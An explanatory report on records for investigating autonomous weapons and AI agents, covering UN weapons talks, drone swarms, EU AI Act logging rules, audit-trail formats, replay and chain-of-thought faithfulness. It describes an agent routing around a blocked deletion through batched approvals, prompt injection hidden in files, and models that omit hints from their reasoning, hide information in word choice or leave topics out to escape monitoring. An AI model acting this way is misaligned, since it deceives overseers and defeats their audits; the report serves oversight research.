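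For a weapon that learns from data, reviewers also have to decide when a software update makes it a new weapon. *Rolling text* (2025), a draft by the UN's group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapons (GGE on LAWS), proposed that states review any change that significantly affects how a weapon identifies, selects or attacks targets. The test is sensible, but the state that made the change would also judge whether it was significant.

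### Traceability in the UN text

The expert group works under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member states that decide by consensus. Between 2024 and 2026, the group drafted elements of a possible international instrument on autonomous weapons. One disputed point was whether a weapon's actions should be traceable, meaning roughly that people could follow a result back through the system and the decisions behind it.

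The December 2025 draft said that states "must ensure effective internal mechanisms" for investigating and reporting incidents that may have broken the laws of war, but it did not mention traceability. At a meeting in January 2026, some participants complained that previously agreed language on predictability, traceability and reliability was missing, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*.

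Language on traceability and explainability returned in the July 2026 draft. The International Committee of the Red Cross's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) describes paragraph 39(c) of the draft as requiring both, along with predictability and reliability. In a United Nations transcript of the talks, Mexico's delegate welcomes the addition of traceability and explainability as a foundation for human control and accountability.

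The group adopted its report on 4 September, after a difficult last day. Tan reports that American and Russian diplomats had deleted the requirement that the weapons work in a "predictable" and "reliable" way, along with references to ethical considerations. *US and Russia Led Efforts to Drop 'Human Review Safeguards' from UN* (Yu, 2026) places the revisions in the final 15 hours. *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (IANS, 2026) reports that the two countries also forced out a requirement for people to review targets that AI had selected. All three accounts draw on the same Washington Post investigation, so they do not independently confirm one another.

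Tan's list of deletions is not exhaustive and does not mention traceability, so it is unclear whether traceability was also deleted. Losing predictability and reliability would matter even if traceability remained. Traceability lets people find out afterwards what went wrong, but blaming a commander for the result is fair mainly when the commander could have foreseen it, which depends on the weapon being predictable.

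Even under the July wording, a state could have built a fully traceable weapon, investigated an incident internally and told the victims nothing. The draft would have helped to create evidence, but outsiders would still have needed a separate right to see it.

The adopted definition could also affect Article 36 reviews. It covers "a combination of one or more weapons and technological components operating together" that can identify, select and attack a target without human intervention. Earlier drafts required the parts to be functionally integrated. In a modern network, one sensor may find a target, another may confirm it and a separate machine may fire, and these roles can change from hour to hour. EJIL:Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) argues that under the new wording it may be impossible to tell in advance which combination counts as the weapon, and that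 states might have to review sensors and software that are not themselves weapons.

The group's chair said the change of wording made no real difference. If the new wording does have the broader meaning, it would place a heavy burden on states. It might also help investigators, because the weapon's own log in a network of this kind may contain only an instruction to attack certain coordinates, and the reason for that instruction would be in another machine.

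### The November 2026 review conference

The convention's member states met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November to decide what to do with the text. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed negotiations on rules to limit machines' ability to kill without human control or accountability, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The UN secretary-general, the pope, the Red Cross and about 100 countries supported binding rules. Halfway through the week, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots put the number of countries at 98 in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*.

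Reuters' *States Agree to UN Talks Aiming to Regulate 'Killer Robots' by 2028* (2026) reports that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed a commitment to binding rules. The United States and Russia have long held that existing law is enough. This position has some merit, because the laws of war already forbid attacks on civilians with any weapon. But existing law does not specify what an autonomous weapon must record, and a general duty to obey the law is hard to enforce when only the army that used the weapon knows what it did.

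Supporters want rules that go beyond existing law. The Red Cross would ban autonomous weapons that target people, partly because it doubts that they can reliably spare soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. The reported deaths near Bakhmut raise the same doubt. Such a ban would also require simpler evidence, since investigators would need to show only that a weapon was built to attack people, which they can often do with recovered software.

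The conference's members will "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" by 2028 rather than negotiate a treaty, and they have not settled whether the result will be legally binding. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, reports that at about two in the morning on the last night, the proposed text still included "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and they were gone by half past three.

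People who had followed the talks disagreed about how much this achieved. *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) quotes the Swiss foreign ministry as calling it a significant step forward. Løvold thinks that Russia and the United States have kept a veto over any binding rules, and that states that want such rules will have to pursue them elsewhere. Løvold's reading is more convincing, given what happened on the final night. Before the conference, Human Rights Watch had judged in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) that even the weakened September text was a sufficient basis for negotiations, so its content was probably not the main obstacle.

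Countries could negotiate a treaty faster outside the convention, but it would bind only those that joined. If the United States and Russia stayed out, it would not require them to release the records of Minab or Zaporizhzhia.

### Where a swarm leaves room for a human decision

Swarms make it even harder to tell who decided, because many drones contribute to one attack. Burak Oktenli, a specialist in the governance of autonomous systems, argues in the Lieber Institute's *Whose Decision Was It?* (2026) that the rule for combining the drones' readings determines where investigators can find a human decision. Engineers and commanders choose this rule before the swarm flies. If it doesn't require a person's judgement during the attack, investigators can't find a human decision there.

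Oktenli describes three ways to organize a group of drones. In a small team, the drones may attack a target only when it meets every drone's own threshold. In a large distributed operation, success depends on enough drones reaching their targets, and reviewers can learn little from any single drone's conduct about whether the whole attack was lawful. In a group with a leader, one drone coordinates the others. This makes responsibility easier to locate, but anyone who deceives the leader misleads the whole group.

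A simplified example with invented numbers shows how much can depend on the rule. Suppose five drones examine a civilian bus, each with a 10% chance of mistaking it for a military lorry. Assume at first that their errors are independent.

| Rule for attacking | Chance of attacking the bus |
| --- | --- |
| All five drones must identify a lorry | 0.001% |
| At least three of the five must identify a lorry | About 0.9% |
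| The leader alone must identify a lorry | 10% |

The errors would probably not be independent, because drones with the same software, looking at the same bus in the same fog, will tend to make the same mistake. If they always erred together, the chance would be 10% under every rule, and voting would add no safety.

Suppose that the swarm uses the three-of-five rule and destroys the bus. A perfect log would show that drones 1, 3 and 4 identified a lorry, while drones 2 and 5 identified a bus. This would explain the attack completely, but the log would contain no human decision. The human decision was to require three votes instead of five, and somebody may have made it in an office two years earlier. Investigators would have to look for it in design papers and test reports, and ask whether anyone had checked how often the drones made the same mistake.

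Oktenli says that responsibility is relatively easy to trace in the small team because its human confirmations are explicit and recorded. The requirement that all members agree does not provide this advantage. If five drones reach a unanimous verdict without human approval, an investigator can trace responsibility no more easily than if three had won a vote.

The engineers also need not decide everything. A manufacturer could let the commander choose between three votes and five before each mission, and the launch settings would then record a decision by a named person close to the event. Someone would still have to design that choice into the system, which supports Oktenli's larger point. The record would not settle whether the law holds the commander responsible for the choice.

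Oktenli considers a tamper-evident record, in which later changes can be detected, necessary for any honest investigation. He wants it to show when the sensors disagreed, what probability the system assigned to its conclusion, what led to that conclusion, and whether the conclusion kept changing, as it did in Uber's software in Tempe. But such a record cannot prove that the sensor data was accurate. An enemy might feed a swarm slightly false information for weeks while the logs remained orderly and consistent. Oktenli therefore wants armies to check the integrity of the incoming data as well as the logs. The Patriot cases suggest that unintentional errors can also produce an orderly but false record, without any enemy deception.

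His main proposal is that an Article 36 review should cover the combining rule, and that the reviewer should be able to say, before the swarm flies, where a person's judgement comes into each way of operating it. This looks practical even for networks whose members keep changing, because one rule is easier to review than every possible combination of drones. The review would also leave a dated document with names on it, which would survive the loss of every drone. But the document would normally stay secret, so it would help a military prosecutor far more than the family of someone on the bus.

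## What logs are required or proposed for AI agents?

An attack drone carries any log it keeps on board and will often destroy it on impact. An AI agent works by sending requests from one computer to another, and several companies may each record the requests they handle. Investigators are therefore more likely to find several partial logs than none at all, but the companies that hold them may not want to share them.

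### Where an agent leaves traces

Suppose an accounting firm tells an agent to delete duplicate files from its online storage, and the agent deletes a customer's tax records. The agent software passes the instruction to an AI model, which usually runs on the servers of another company, the model provider. The model proposes a deletion. The agent software passes the proposal to a tool, in this case a small program that connects to storage accounts, and the tool sends a command to the storage service.

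| Party | What it probably holds | What its log can't show alone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model provider | The text the model received, and its proposal to delete the files | Whether the deletion went ahead |
| Whoever runs the agent software | The firm's instruction, the order of the steps, approvals and failed attempts | What the storage service did with the command |
| Tool supplier | The command and the name of the folder | What the firm had asked for |
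| Storage service | The account, the time and the names of the deleted files | Whether a person or an agent was using the account |

If an employee lent an agent her login and it deleted files, the storage service's log would record her as the person who deleted them. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) discuss this problem in the companion report to the Singapore Consensus, a statement of AI safety research priorities. They favour credentials that identify the agent as an agent and prove whom it is acting for. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent already signs its web requests, so a website can check that they came from it.

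The storage service would also have no record of anything that happened before the final command. For example, the agent might have tried to delete the whole folder, been stopped by a safety rule, and then asked an employee to approve the files in small batches. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example of an agent that sends an email after a policy check has blocked its first version. A log of only the final action would omit the blocked attempt, which is the best evidence that somebody had warning and could have prevented the harm.

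### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act contains the most explicit legal duty to keep such logs, but the duty does not apply yet. It covers "high-risk" systems, which include those for sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as choosing job applicants, assessing creditworthiness and policing. An AI system can also be high-risk if it is a safety component of a product, such as a medical device, that is regulated under a law listed in Annex I.

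The accounting firm's agent would probably be in neither group, so the Act's logging rules would not apply to it even after they take effect. An agent that ranked job applicants would normally be covered. The Act has no separate logging rule for agents, though its 2026 amendments include "Agentic AI" in a list of technologies that defines which systems an assessment body is qualified to check.

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires a high-risk system to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" throughout its lifetime. The log must record events that help identify risks and substantial changes to the system, help the provider monitor it after sale, and help the deployer monitor it during use (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 12*). The provider is whoever develops the system, or has it developed, and markets it under its own name. The deployer is whoever uses it, except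 for personal, non-professional purposes.

Article 12 mostly leaves open what to record, as aai-institute's *Record-keeping* points out. It is specific only about remote biometric identification, such as finding a face in a crowd with cameras. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and the identity of the people who verified the result. An inquiry could then question those people. Article 12 does not require this identification for other systems, so a log could comply without naming the person who approved an agent's action.

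Article 12 also does not expressly require logs to be tamper-proof, or even tamper-evident. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to resist attacks by unauthorised outsiders, but this does not cover a company altering its own log. Bengio and colleagues cite Article 12 as the most explicit of several official rules and recommendations, and conclude that regulators are converging on logs that are automatic, tamper-evident and detailed enough to reconstruct decisions. Of these three properties, Article 12 plainly requires only that logs be automatic.

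Article 19 requires providers to keep logs for at least six months, or longer if the system's purpose calls for it, unless other law provides otherwise (*Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, a copy of the text published by the law firm Mishcon de Reya). Article 26(6), also reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, sets the same minimum for deployers. Both duties cover only logs under the company's own control.

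That condition matters for agents because their records are scattered. If the accounting agent were high-risk, its vendor would have to keep the logs held on the vendor's servers, and the firm would have to keep its own. The storage service is normally neither provider nor deployer, so the six-month rule would not cover its logs. Article 25 partly fills this gap by requiring a provider to agree in writing with its suppliers of models, tools and services on the information and technical access it needs to comply with the Act. A careful provider could use that agreement to secure its suppliers' logs, but the article doesn't specifically require this.

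Six months may also be too short. The accounting firm's customer might not look for the records until the next annual tax return. If that were eight months later, the firm could have lawfully deleted the log by then. Cockpit voice recorders have similarly overwritten recordings of near misses that nobody reported in time.

### Exclusions and new dates

The AI Act does not apply to systems that companies or states supply or use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2*. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 24* gives as one reason that public international law already governs defence. A European drone maker could therefore build a weapon with no log without breaching the Act. But because the exclusion covers only systems used or supplied exclusively for these purposes, a company that also sold its target-recognition software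 to the police could not rely on it for those sales.

Cars and aircraft are also mostly outside Article 12. EU lawmakers left them to vehicle and aviation rules, which must take the Act's requirements into account. The 2026 amendments moved machinery, which includes many industrial robots, into the same category. The European Commission has to write equivalent requirements, including on logs, into the machinery rules by August 2028. For the remaining products in Annex I, the Commission can limit the logging duties where product law already gives at least equal protection.

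The amendments in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026) also postponed the duties. The amendments took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the logging rules for Annex III systems were due to apply.

| Systems | Old date | Date now in force |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sensitive uses in Annex III | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Products in Annex I | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

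The lawmakers cited delays in technical standards and in national authorities' preparations as reasons. They did not change the wording of Articles 12, 19 or 26.

A system already on the market when the rules start to apply is exempt unless its design later changes significantly. A recruitment agent sold in November 2027 and not significantly changed afterwards might never need a compliant log. Providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design hasn't changed. The exemption may not last long for agents, since companies update them often, but somebody will have to decide which updates count as significant.

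The amendments give the EU's AI Office a useful new power to order companies under its direct supervision to retain any data it considers necessary to check compliance. It can fine companies that refuse. An order can stop a company from deleting a log but can't recover one that is already gone. The office may use what it collects only for the purposes of the Act, so an order would not by itself give an injured customer evidence for a lawsuit.

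### The standards are still unsettled

Technical standards normally define what a good log looks like for companies that want to comply. In 2025, the international bodies ISO and IEC circulated a draft of ISO/IEC 24970, which covers logging by AI systems. A European committee has been drafting prEN 18229-1, which covers logging, transparency and human oversight.

The European text could have more legal effect. Systems that follow a standard are presumed to meet the corresponding requirements of the Act if the EU approves the standard for this purpose and publishes its reference in the Official Journal. An ISO standard has this effect only if the European standards bodies adopt it and the EU lists it there.

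Unlike the previous two, *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) is specifically about agents. It proposes a log format that requires twelve fields in every entry.

| Field | What it holds |
| --- | --- |
| record_id | A unique identifier for the entry |
| timestamp | When the event happened |
| agent_id | Which agent acted |
| agent_version | The version of the agent's software |
| session_id | Which run of the agent the entry belongs to |
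| action_type | One of seven types, such as a tool call, a decision or an error |
| action_detail | Details that depend on the type of action |
| outcome | Success, failure, timeout, denied or escalated |
| trust_level | How strong the checks on the agent's identity were, from L0 to L4 |
| parent_record_id | The identifier of the previous entry |
| prev_hash | A hash of the previous entry, meaning a short fingerprint that would change if someone altered that entry |
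| record_phase | Whether the entry was made before, during or after the action |

Sharif added the last field in the August 2026 version because a log written entirely after the event can't prove that anything checked an action beforehand. That version requires high-risk systems to log an entry before any action that changes something outside the agent, such as a database. If the accounting agent followed that rule, its log would have an entry from before the files disappeared, showing whether the software had authorised the deletion.

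None of the required fields is reserved for the person who gave the agent its task. The name of the AI model and the record of a person overriding the agent are both optional. An entry for a tool call must include the tool's name but needs only a hash of the instructions sent to it, so the log could show that the agent used a delete command without showing which folder it deleted. Investigators with a list of the firm's folders could hash the command for each one and look for a match, but they couldn't do this with a long or unpredictable instruction.

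The proposal is also far from being a standard. Anyone can submit a draft to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards, but an individual draft has no formal standing unless the IETF takes it up, reviews it and approves it. The IETF lists Sharif's March version as an individual draft with no path to publication assigned. The August version expires on 19 February 2027 and, according to its own notice, should be cited only as "work in progress".

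Its account of the law contains mistakes too. The August version still gives August 2026 as the start of the EU logging duty, although the EU had postponed the duty the month before. It also wrongly says that Article 12 requires logs to conform to recognised standards. A company should not assume that adopting the format guarantees compliance, though these errors don't make the format itself bad.

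### What researchers want agents to record

*Visibility into AI Agents*, a 2024 paper by Alan Chan and colleagues, treats logs as one of three measures that work together, along with identifiers, which show that an agent is involved and which one, and real-time monitoring, which can flag a problem while the agent is still working. In the accounting case, an identifier would have shown the storage service that an agent was using the account, and monitoring might have stopped the deletion partway, but only the log would have been much help the next morning.

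Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan identify what can cause an incident, then work out what evidence investigators need. They distinguish factors in the system itself, such as its training data, from factors in its surroundings and errors in the agent's reasoning. The accounting agent may have had a poorly designed deletion tool, been hijacked by an instruction hidden in one of the files (an attack known as prompt injection), or misunderstood "duplicate".

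The storage service's log would be identical in all three cases. To tell them apart, investigators would need the text the agent read, the steps it took, documentation of the system and information about its tools. Ezell and colleagues want developers and deployers to keep this material and give it to investigators on request. The list goes well beyond Article 12 and is more useful for establishing why an agent acted.

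Nian and colleagues name five conditions a record must meet for an auditor to reach a defensible verdict on an agent's action. They argue that if a record fails any one of them, the verdict is incomplete or untrustworthy.

| Condition | The auditor's question | How the accounting log could fail |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Action recoverability | What happened? | It records a delete command but not the folder |
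| Lifecycle coverage | In what context? | It omits a blocked first attempt |
| Policy checkability | Did the action follow the rules? | It has no field for approvals |
| Responsibility attribution | Who or what was responsible? | It names the agent that sent the command, but not the one that delegated the job |
| Evidence integrity | Can the auditor trust the record? | An employee could edit it without leaving a trace |

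The paper includes a short proof about the third condition. If a rule depends on a certain field and no relevant entry contains that field, nobody can decide from the log whether the agent broke the rule. Suppose the firm requires an employee to approve every deletion. A log with no approval field can't show whether the agent complied, however many entries it has. The result is simple, as the paper acknowledges, but it is a good reason to write down the rules before choosing what to log.

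The method works only for rules that a computer can check, such as "get approval before deleting", and not for rules like "delete only files that nobody needs". The five conditions also don't include an explanation of the agent's choice. An auditor could establish that the agent broke the approval rule, and who had set it to work, without learning why it picked the tax records. The material Ezell and colleagues ask for is more promising for explaining that choice.

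Bengio and colleagues propose the fullest record, in which agent developers would log inputs, tool calls, outputs, results and reasoning traces. The traces would show how the agent divided up its goal, which plans it rejected and how the information it retrieved influenced it, though they may not fully reflect the real basis of its decisions. Deployers would protect the logs and set up alerts. If several agents worked together, whoever ran the software coordinating them would have to keep their logs consistent. This division of labour is sensible because it makes someone responsible for joining the logs, but the recommendations are not binding.

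### How far existing agents fall short

The evidence on how well today's agents keep records is weaker than the proposals. *Auditable Agents* reports that an automated scan of six well-known open-source agent projects produced 617 security findings, 269 of them critical. About 64% concerned tools that accept unchecked input from the AI model. Nian and colleagues argue that projects that fail at basic security are unlikely to produce trustworthy records.

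That may be true, but the scan did not measure logging, and a program can accept dangerous input and still log it perfectly. The total of 617 also depends on how much code the scanner examined, and some of the six are research projects, including a simulation of human behaviour and a benchmark for machine-learning experiments. The total is fair evidence of careless security in open-source agents, but we can infer little from it about how well a company could reconstruct an agent's actions.

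None of the tools and proposals in the paper's survey of earlier work met all five conditions, and only two offered any protection against undetected changes. The gradings are the paper's own and are based on published work. Commercial products may have better internal logs than outsiders can see.

Nian and colleagues also report a way to identify who wrote what when the logs are gone. The software slightly adjusts each agent's choice of words according to a secret key, and an auditor with the key can later look for the pattern. In tests with four to six agents, the method attributed 82% to 87% of the text to the right agent. When the researchers removed all the agents' identifiers, the reported score fell to between 21% and 24%. Competing methods scored below 5%, which suggests that the measure is stricter than a simple share of correct guesses. The score may therefore not be comparable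 to the 17% to 25% of correct answers expected from picking one of four to six agents at random.

Even if it worked perfectly, somebody would have to install it before the incident, and it would identify only the author of a text. It could help determine which of several agents had written a defamatory report, but it would be little use to the accounting firm, whose agent left no text in the storage account where files went missing.

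### Objections to keeping more

Logging seems to add little delay, though companies may still object to its cost. Nian and colleagues tested a program that checks each tool call before it runs and writes a signed record of it. The program added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call, which would come to less than two seconds for an agent that made 200 calls. An AI model typically takes between 1 and 30 seconds to produce a single response.

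Checking calls was more of a burden than recording them. The program wrongly flagged 1.2% of harmless calls, which would mean two or three false alarms in a job of 200 calls. A company that wanted only a log could avoid these by letting every call through. The researchers built the program themselves and have not tested a complete audit on a working system, so staff time and connecting different suppliers' software could still make the cost much higher. Recording only actions with outside effects would reduce the cost.

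Privacy is a harder problem because the accounting agent's full log might contain the tax records the agent deleted and anything the firm's staff had typed. Bengio and colleagues, citing Google's approach to agent security, warn that such logs become targets for attackers. European data protection law also limits how much personal data a company may keep.

Sharif proposes storing hashes instead of the data, and letting a company erase an entry's contents while leaving a marker in its place. This protects the customer but makes investigation harder. Investigators can use a hash to confirm that a document somebody else kept is the one the agent read, but if nobody kept a copy, they can't recover the text from the hash. A better compromise for serious incidents would be to encrypt the full text, restrict who can open it and delete it after a fixed period. Nian and colleagues suggest similar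 measures but concede that they have not shown which ones would preserve enough detail for an audit.

Complete logs can also reveal developers' trade secrets, such as the hidden instructions they give their agents and the way the agents' tools fit together. As with carmakers' data, this justifies keeping logs confidential but not doing without them. The EU amendments protect business secrets when the AI Office gives others access to its files, but they also let the office disclose whatever it needs to prove an infringement. The accounting firm's customer has no similar way to obtain the logs and would probably have to ask a court for them.

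Another complaint is that companies will fill disks with logs that nobody reads. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, says that most mid-sized companies have retention policies but often can't prove that these cover the AI systems in question, or that anyone knows how to retrieve the logs. Bengio and colleagues recommend alerts and dashboards, and cite OpenAI's proposal for an "action ledger" where users can see what an agent has done for them. With such a ledger, the firm might have noticed the missing tax records while the storage service could still restore them.

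For accountability, somebody must be able to find and interpret the log after an incident. Nobody needs to read it every day, just as nobody listens to most cockpit recordings. A company can easily test whether its logs are usable by choosing an old job at random and asking its staff to reconstruct it.

### Agents that people run themselves

All these proposals assume that a company keeps records. That assumption fails for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. When someone runs one on a home computer, no model provider sees the conversation, and the user can turn off or delete the agent software's log. Bengio and colleagues estimate that open-weight models are 3 to 12 months behind the most capable closed ones, and link them to many cases of misuse. They also report that OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, and its derivatives have become the fastest-growing open-source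 projects in history.

Article 26(6) of the AI Act does not require people who use agents for private purposes to keep logs, because the Act does not count them as deployers. A Chinese cybersecurity body has recommended complete audit logs for OpenClaw, but private users can ignore that recommendation. Even if a user keeps a log, an agent running with its owner's full permissions could delete it by mistake along with other files, or an attacker who hijacked the agent could delete it deliberately.

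An agent usually has to use somebody else's service to harm somebody else. If a privately run agent sends threatening emails or breaks into an account, the email company or the account's host may have a record, even if the agent's owner has deleted the agent's logs. *Visibility into AI Agents* therefore considers what companies that rent out computing power or provide online services could do when no single company runs the agent. For example, a bank could refuse instructions from agents that don't identify their owners.

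Such a refusal would work reasonably well for banks, which already have to know their customers. It would be a bad rule for the whole internet, because websites would have to check whether every visitor was a person, and anonymous users would lose their privacy. It would also give the largest online companies more power to decide whose agents may operate. A dishonest owner could still tell an agent to pose as a person.

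Records kept by outside services also cover only activity on those services. An email company can show which account sent a threat, when, and perhaps from which internet address. It can't show whether the agent's owner asked for the threat, gave a vague instruction that the agent misinterpreted, or had lost control of the agent to someone else. If the owner kept no records, investigators may be able to identify who ran the agent but not what that person told it to do.

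## What must a record contain to explain a decision, and how much storage does that take?

The owner of an autonomous system can record its actions, its inputs and outputs, or the computation that turns those inputs into outputs.

Suppose a delivery robot drives into a person on a pavement. A record of its actions shows that it kept going at 6 km/h and didn't brake. A record of inputs and outputs adds the camera images and the recogniser's output, for example "shadow, 71%". A record of internal computation contains the millions of intermediate numbers the neural network calculated in getting from the image to the label.

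| An inquiry's question | Actions | Inputs and outputs | Internal computation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What happened? | The machine's own movements or commands | Also the scene, as far as the sensors captured it | Adds nothing |
| Why did the system do it? | Hardly at all | Which stage failed; allows investigators to test causes | Sometimes which features of the input mattered |
| Who set it up or let it act? | No | Yes, if the log includes instructions, settings and approvals | Adds nothing |
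| Could anyone have prevented it? | How much time there was | Also what warning there was | Very little |

Most of the benefit comes from adding inputs and outputs to the record. A network's internal values are hard to interpret, because no label marks the number that stands for "person", if any single number does. Investigators also rarely need a stored copy of these values, because anyone with the same network and inputs can recalculate them.

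### What exact replay requires

Investigators can replay a decision exactly if the record preserves four things.

- The inputs: for the robot, these are the images its recogniser received. For an AI agent, they include the developer's hidden instructions and every reply from a tool, because a web page the agent read may have changed since.
- The model version: this fixes the weights, the numbers that the network learned in training.
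- The settings: one might be a rule that the robot brakes only if the recogniser is at least 60% sure of a person.
- The random choices: a language model gives a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of one), and the software usually picks a token at random according to those probabilities.

Suppose a model gives 60% to "delete" and 40% to "ask", and the software chooses between them by drawing a random number between 0 and 1. If it draws 0.57, the agent deletes the files, and if it draws 0.63, the agent asks first. Software normally generates these numbers from a starting value called a seed, so investigators who know the seed can repeat the draws.

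Recording the seed isn't always enough. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that the seed fixes the random choices but doesn't prevent small differences in the arithmetic. Computers round their results, so the order in which they add numbers can change the sum. If a computer that keeps only three significant digits adds 4 to 1,000, it rounds 1,004 back to 1,000, and adding another 4 changes nothing. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. Real chips keep more digits, but *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) shows that the order of adding 0.1, −0.1 and 0.2 can still affect the last digits of the stored result.

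These differences usually have no effect, because the most probable token stays the most probable. But *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) points out that if two tokens are almost tied, a tiny difference can reverse their order. The model then writes a different word, which can change everything after it.

In September 2025, the AI company Thinking Machines Lab traced much of this variation to how servers group requests, according to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026). A server processes several customers' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order of the additions. So the accounting firm's agent in the earlier example might have deleted the tax records partly because of how many other customers were using the service at the time. The firm's log could contain every word and setting without showing this.

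### How close engineers have come to exact replay

Thinking Machines Lab's remedy was to make the chip add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size. This works, but it slows down every request, including those nobody will need to repeat. *LLM-42* (2026) proposes generating text at full speed, checking it against a repeatable calculation, and going back to correct any mismatch. The amount of extra computation then depends mostly on how many requests need to be repeatable. *BlockLock* (2026) instead runs the selected requests in batches of a fixed shape, which produces identical results with standard software.

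*Vosti* (2026) argues that the whole serving system has to behave consistently, not just the arithmetic, because the scheduler that divides up the work and the cache that stores earlier results determine what the chip receives.

*Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* calls exact replay a tractable engineering problem, and these results support that. But someone has to turn it on before the incident, and according to *BlockLock*, today's services don't offer it in practice. Exact replay can also be fragile. *Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026) describes a system that uses replay to work out which of several cooperating machines contributed to an accident. Du and Chen had to run their replays one at a time on an otherwise idle server, because running several at once broke the exact match, even in a mode designed to prevent this.

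A robot's decisions are easier to replay if it runs its own recogniser on one image at a time, because no other customers share its chip. Investigators should still use the same type of chip, since another type may add numbers in a different order, which can change the result.

For AI agents, an exact match matters less if the log contains the words the agent produced. Investigators can feed that text back into the model and recalculate the probability of each token. Because the log supplies every word, a rounding difference can't change the text that follows. If they find that "delete" had a probability of 50.01% and "ask" had 49.99%, they have learned that the decision was nearly a coin toss, which is more useful than getting "delete" a second time. They need access to the version of the model the agent used, so if the model is closed, the provider must have kept that version and be willing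 to cooperate.

### Replay as a test of causes

Investigators can explain a decision by changing one input and seeing whether the decision changes. Repeating the decision is not enough. If they suspect that an instruction hidden in a file made the accounting agent delete the tax records, they can run the agent 100 times with the instruction and 100 times without it. If the agent deletes the records in 90 runs with the instruction and 3 without, they have good evidence that the instruction was the cause, even though no single run has to match the original.

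*Thought Branches* (2025) applies a similar method within a model's reasoning, restarting the model from different sentences to find where a piece of information begins to shift the answer. The paper notes that the information may bias the answer slightly, with the effect building up mostly without being mentioned, so a person reading the text would probably miss it.

Du and Chen's results suggest that being able to replay a failure helps in assigning responsibility for it. On failures in a group of AI agents solving maths problems, their method's error in assigning responsibility was about 0.17, against 0.59 for an AI model that only read the log. On 184 logs from another collection, which could not be re-run, the method named the right agent 41% of the time, no better than the 41% to 51% achieved by AI models that read the logs. Replay accounts for only part of the improvement in the first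 test, because the method also used a list of each agent's duties, and its error was 0.41 without that list. The tests used simulations, not physical robots.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, has asked for similar access for investigators. According to The Decoder, METR wants them to be able to see complete transcripts, interview staff, run all the models involved, and reproduce the behaviour in similar situations.

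### Why written reasoning can mislead an inquiry

An agent's written reasoning can leave out things that influenced its decision, so it may not fully explain why the agent acted.

To test whether a model's written reasoning includes what influenced its answer, researchers ask it a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a particular answer, such as a remark that a professor favours option B. If the model switches to B, the hint probably influenced it. The researchers then check whether its written reasoning mentions the hint.

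The best-known results come from Chen and colleagues' *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), which used six kinds of hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints that had changed its answers only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Reasoning that omitted the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so investigators shouldn't assume that a detailed explanation is complete.

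Young repeated the test on 12 models that anyone can download, using 498 questions and 41,832 runs. The rate at which hints were acknowledged in the reasoning varied from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Across the models, it was 53.9% for hints that appealed to someone's opinion and 35.5% for those that appealed to consistency.

These rates affect how much an inquiry can infer when the reasoning doesn't mention an influence. Suppose investigators start out thinking there is a 50% chance that a hidden instruction influenced an agent, and then find no mention of it. If the model mentions such influences 25% of the time, and never mentions an instruction that had no effect, the chance falls only to 43%. With a mention rate of 90%, it falls to 9%. The calculation is illustrative, and a rate measured on quiz questions may not apply to an agent handling files.

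The rates are uncertain. When Young had three methods classify the same 10,276 changed answers, the overall rates differed by as much as 12.9 percentage points. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) also objects that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. That is fair, since a short account of a decision always omits something, but an investigator may need the detail that the model left out.

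*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) describes three ways a model's written reasoning can fail to match its computation, and no single test detects all three. The model may settle on an answer and then write a justification. It may need to write the text to reach the answer, even though the words don't reflect how it gets there. Or its choice of words may encode information that a reader can't see.

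### Has written reasoning become more reliable?

The latest evidence is mixed on whether reasoning becomes more faithful as models improve. Davies and Bearman report that Anthropic still finds unfaithful reasoning in its own tests, though less of it in more powerful models. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was less faithful than an earlier model's in some situations. No leading developer publishes a full set of faithfulness tests, so outsiders can't confidently say which trend is more typical.

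A newer problem is that models can do more without writing anything down. The UK AI Security Institute found that, without writing out any steps, GPT-6 Astra could solve maths problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes, according to ifeng's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). Recent models were also better at leaving a specified topic out of their reasoning when told to, though they struggled to do this over tens of thousands of words. The institute did not measure how often models do this without being told.

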